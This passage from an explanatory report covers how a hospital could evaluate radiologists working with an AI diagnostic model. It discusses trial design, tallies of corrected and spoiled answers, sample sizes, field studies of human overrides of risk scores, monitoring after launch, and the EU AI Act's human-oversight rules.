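The difference between C and A is the benefit of the model's advice. If C also beats B, the pair has achieved synergy. The difference between D and C is the effect of the explanations, and the difference between E and D is the effect of retraining. Arm B adds almost no work because the model can process every film in minutes, yet most researchers in the generative AI experiments left it out.

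An improvement from C to D doesn't prove that the content of the explanations helped. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which some people saw highlights on the words that mattered to the model and others saw highlights on random words. The real highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and the random ones by 7, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. The hospital could therefore add a group that sees heatmaps taken from other films.

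Comparing E with D is harder. If the hospital tests D in January and E in June, the radiologists have had five months of practice in between. If it reuses the films they corrected, the model has already learned the answers and the radiologists may remember them. Fresh films, with both arms running at the same time, solve these problems. Even then, the retrained model may be better only because it has seen more films. To check, the developers can retrain three copies of the original model:

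- one on the new films, their diagnoses and the radiologists' marks;
- one on the same films and diagnoses, without the marks;
- one with marks of the same size in random places.

If the second copy improves as much as the first, the radiologists' marks added nothing. The third copy tests whether the content of the feedback matters, as the random judgements did in the experiment with brightness squares. The hospital should also run all three copies alone on the fresh films, because people do not always make better decisions with a better model.

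### Errors corrected and right answers spoiled

To see how the radiologists used the advice, the hospital needs to record the radiologist's first answer, the model's answer and the radiologist's final decision for each film, because final accuracy alone can't show this. In this invented example, the radiologist reads 80% of 1,000 films correctly on her own, and the model reads 88% correctly.

| First answer | Model's answer | Films | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
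|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | 126 | 54 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 886 | 114 |

The final accuracy is 88.6%, slightly better than the model's. "Errors corrected" can refer to the radiologist's errors or to the model's, so a report should give both:

- The advice corrected 126 of her 200 errors (63%) and spoiled 40 of her 800 right answers (5%).
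- She corrected 60 of the model's 120 errors (50%) and overturned 54 of its 880 right answers (6.1%).

The first pair of figures measures how much the model helps her, and the second measures how much she helps the model. The table also shows overreliance: of the 100 films where she was right and the model was wrong, she switched to the model's answer on 40. Of the 180 where she was wrong and the model was right, she kept her own answer on 54. The hospital should also record the time per film and calculate every figure separately for each patient group.

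*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports most of these figures for 13 doctors in South Korea. Each doctor diagnosed 100 images of eardrums, first alone and three months later with a model's answers but no explanations. Across the 1,300 readings, 384 wrong diagnoses became right and 46 right ones became wrong. These were about 82% of the doctors' initial errors and 5.5% of their initial right answers, calculated from the reported accuracies. The median reading took three seconds both times.

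| Group | Alone | With the model | Followed the model when it contradicted their first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors (3) | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Senior residents (5) | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% |
| Junior residents (5) | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% |

The model alone diagnosed about 95% of the images correctly, so every group would have done better on average by always accepting its answer. Doctors rejected the model's answer in 104 of the 499 cases where it contradicted their first diagnosis, and they were right in only 31.7% of those 104 cases. The test may have favoured the model, because the researchers kept only images on which two specialists had agreed. Some diagnoses would also have changed on a second reading without advice, but no group reread the images unaided, so the number is unknown.

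### How many decisions, and from how many experts

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance (called the power) of finding a real one. The values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula correspond to these two choices:

decisions per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

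These 900 decisions have to be independent, and repeated decisions by the same person are not. If one radiologist is unusually careful, that affects all of her films. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of decisions by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of decisions per expert, and *ρ* measures how much more alike one expert's results are than results from different experts, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (identical). If ten radiologists each read 90 films and *ρ* is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.05 = 5.45, so their 900 decisions give about as much information as 165 independent ones.

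Having each radiologist read more films would hardly help, because at this value of *ρ* one expert's decisions can never count as more than 1 / 0.05 = 20 independent ones. Eight experts provide at most 160 and twelve at most 240. In Furby and colleagues' study, 12 clinicians made 120 decisions about skin images, which count as about 83 independent ones by the same calculation. A comparison of two arms would need 1,800, so the lack of a significant benefit from their sliders is very weak evidence that the sliders don't help.

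A hospital can do better by having each radiologist read some films with explanations and others without. This cancels out differences in general skill, so the test needs fewer decisions. Half of the radiologists should see explanations on one set of films and half on the other, so that an easy set doesn't favour either condition. Kraft and colleagues' sleep study didn't balance its sets this way, a flaw that more scorers would not have fixed.

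Even this design needs a reasonable number of experts, because explanations may help some people and mislead others. Yi and colleagues calculated their uncertainty ranges by resampling the images but not the doctors. The range for the three professors, 85.3% to 93.3%, therefore shows how they might do on other images but is a poor guide to how other professors might do.

Measuring results by patient group requires even larger samples. If a group makes up 10% of the films, the hospital needs about 9,000 independent decisions per arm to detect the same five-point rise within that group.

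### The most that an explanation could add

Before paying for such a trial, the hospital can estimate whether explanations could improve decisions at all. To do this, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how each piece of information relates to the true diagnosis. Software computes an explanation from the film and the model's output, so an ideal decision-maker who already had both would learn nothing from it. An explanation can only help real people use information they already have, so the best score they could reach with one is the score the ideal decision-maker would reach from the film.

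They define three quantities:

1. The theoretic value is the ideal decision-maker's score with all the information about each case, minus the best score possible without looking at any case.
2. The human-complementary value is the same full-information score, minus the best score possible from people's existing decisions alone.
3. The behavioural value is the improvement that real people show when an experimenter gives them explanations.

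Suppose answering "no pneumonia" for every patient would be right 70% of the time, radiologists who see the model's answer are right 88% of the time, and perfect use of the films would give 91%. The theoretic value is 21 points, the gap between 70% and 91%, but no explanation could improve the radiologists' decisions by more than three points. Detecting a rise from 88% to 91% takes about 1,600 independent decisions per arm by the sample-size formula, so the hospital might reasonably spend the money on something else.

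Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information beyond people's own decisions and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues made the calculation after the experiment, but they could have predicted this result from a pilot without explanations.

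To estimate the ceiling for X-rays, the researchers have to group similar images, which loses detail that a good radiologist might use. If the radiologist also knows things that the X-ray doesn't show, Guo and colleagues would raise the ceiling.

### Weak substitutes for real decisions

Trials with specialists are expensive, so researchers often use measures that are easier to collect. Ratings of trust or confidence are the easiest, but they can rise along with errors. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for signs of disease in the oesophagus with and without AI. With AI, they corrected 91 wrong answers and changed 31 right answers to wrong ones. Their average confidence rose from 3.44 to 4.23 on the answers they corrected and from 2.80 to 3.77 on the answers they changed to wrong ones, though the second increase could be due to chance.

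In another common test, people guess the model's output. This shows whether a radiologist knows what the model will do, but not whether she can tell when it is wrong. For example, she might mistake an old scar for pneumonia herself, and so correctly predict that the model will call it pneumonia.

Members of the public are easier to recruit than radiologists, but they lack the knowledge experts use to question the model. Gaube and colleagues' experiment with annotated X-rays showed that even results from other doctors may not apply to radiologists.

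The newest substitute is an AI model that takes the place of the human participant. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave adapted versions of five earlier human studies to 14 models that accept both text and images, and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

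| What the original study measured | Average correlation for the 14 models |
|---|---|
| Willingness to watch a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Learning from explanations | 0.71 |
| Accuracy with AI advice | 0.67 |
| Improving a model | 0.57 |
| Willingness to act on advice after a loan refusal | 0.51 |

The overall average was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions have six possible orders, three of which correlate positively with the right one, so random guessing would give a positive correlation half the time. Only four of the 14 models exactly reproduced the human order for accuracy with AI advice, the measure closest to the hospital's problem.

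Two versions of Claude got a correlation of −0.5 on the test on improving a model, which used a study of 70 healthcare professionals. Kenny and colleagues note that the original human results differed only slightly, which makes their order easy to get wrong. They also left a text classification task out of the main results because the models did so well unaided that explanations had little room to help.

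They recommend using AI participants only alongside tests with people. A hospital with six candidate explanations could use several models to choose which to try first, then test those with radiologists. It should not reject an explanation based on the models' results alone, since nobody has shown that the models make the same mistakes as radiologists.

### Overrides in real use

Field data on overrides are scarce, especially in medicine. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies, of which only four reported how often clinicians overrode the system's alerts. The rates ranged from 12% to 38%, but they can't show whether the overrides were right.

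A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study that question. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, without an explanation, and flagged the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a flagged case. The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

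De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers chose to investigate 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They also noticed when scores were too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators later offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15% of those they visited in the second, which suggests that the workers had good reasons for their choices.

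The tool did influence them. For cases that met the threshold when scored correctly, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. It rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children, and showed no clear relationship with neighbourhood poverty.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still look up the original records and had learned to make these decisions without a score. Newer workers might do worse. A wrong score here is one that differed from the intended calculation, so the 57% includes children who may have needed a visit anyway. The researchers also warn against treating adherence to the score as trust in it. A worker can believe a high score and still reject a report because the allegation doesn't justify an investigation.

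The best recent evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in a Colorado county that followed 4,681 children whose cases went to teams of about five social workers. For a random half of households, the team could see a similar score based on family history, again without an explanation. Children in those households had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated the same share of cases overall, but they shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm without simply following the score.

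The researchers kept each household in its original group when someone reported it again, so families in the control group never had a score during the trial. The law and practical constraints ruled out an AI-only arm. Simulations suggested that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have alone, but this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. A combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had not specified the index in advance. Gaps in harm between racial, ethnic, income and sex groups halved, but the changes were not statistically significant.

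Judges deciding on bail did much worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. In the working-paper version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. One likely reason for the contrast is that the Colorado score left out the current allegation, which the workers had just heard in full, so they had important information to add. The studies also used different methods and measured different outcomes, so they can't show that social workers are better than judges at using algorithms.

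Human review can fail on the recommendations that most need correcting. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. A hospital therefore needs to know how well its own radiologists override the AI's recommendations.

### Monitoring after launch

A trial describes the model and the radiologists at one point in time, and both can change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. The hospital's software should therefore log, for every film, the radiologist's first answer, the model's answer, the final decision, the time taken, whether the radiologist opened the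 explanation, and the model version. When a later scan settles the diagnosis, the hospital can add it to the log and recalculate the table of corrected and spoiled answers.

The log will not reveal every problem. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) describes "AI omission trust", in which a clinician takes the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well. If the model misses a nodule and the radiologist then looks less carefully, the miss is recorded as the radiologist's oversight, with no override. AI omission trust is still a hypothesis, but the records do have this gap. To find missed cases, a second radiologist could reread a random sample of films that both the first radiologist and the model called normal. If 1% of such films contain a missed pneumonia that the second reader would recognise, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

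Reviewers should check a sample of accepted answers as well as overrides, because reviewing only overrides misses every error that the radiologist accepted. They also should not punish people for disagreeing with the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding should not harm people's careers where managers measure how fast they work, and that training should include cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

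The hospital can extend that training into daily work with seeded errors, which are old films with known diagnoses and deliberately wrong advice. Radiologists should know that the worklist contains such films but not which ones they are, and the software should reveal each one straight after the decision. The films must never belong to a patient who is waiting for a result. A few seeded errors give only a rough estimate of how often radiologists catch wrong advice. If they catch 15 out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be between 32% and 68%, so the hospital would have to combine results from several months.

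Each update to the model needs its own checks. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from a European industrial research project, recommends evaluating a model's performance and its explanations separately. It also notes that retraining a complex model can take hours or days. A correction may therefore take days to affect the model, so radiologists should be able to see which version they are using.

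Before each update, the hospital could run the new version on current films without showing its answers, and compare it with the old one for each patient group. It should decide beforehand how large a drop in performance would stop the launch. It needs to keep the old model, its explanation software and its training data so that staff can switch back the same day if errors rise. If bad corrections caused the problem, the developers must remove them from the training data, or the errors will return with the next update.

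### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some of this will become a legal duty. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
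- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The article mentions interpretation tools but doesn't prescribe any type of explanation. It also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

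These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cooley reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new schedule covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems; Article 14 is in the second. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. A pneumonia model sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. Most of the technical standards that would help providers show compliance are still in development.

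*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can warn radiologists about overreliance, but the hospital decides how many films each one must read in a night.
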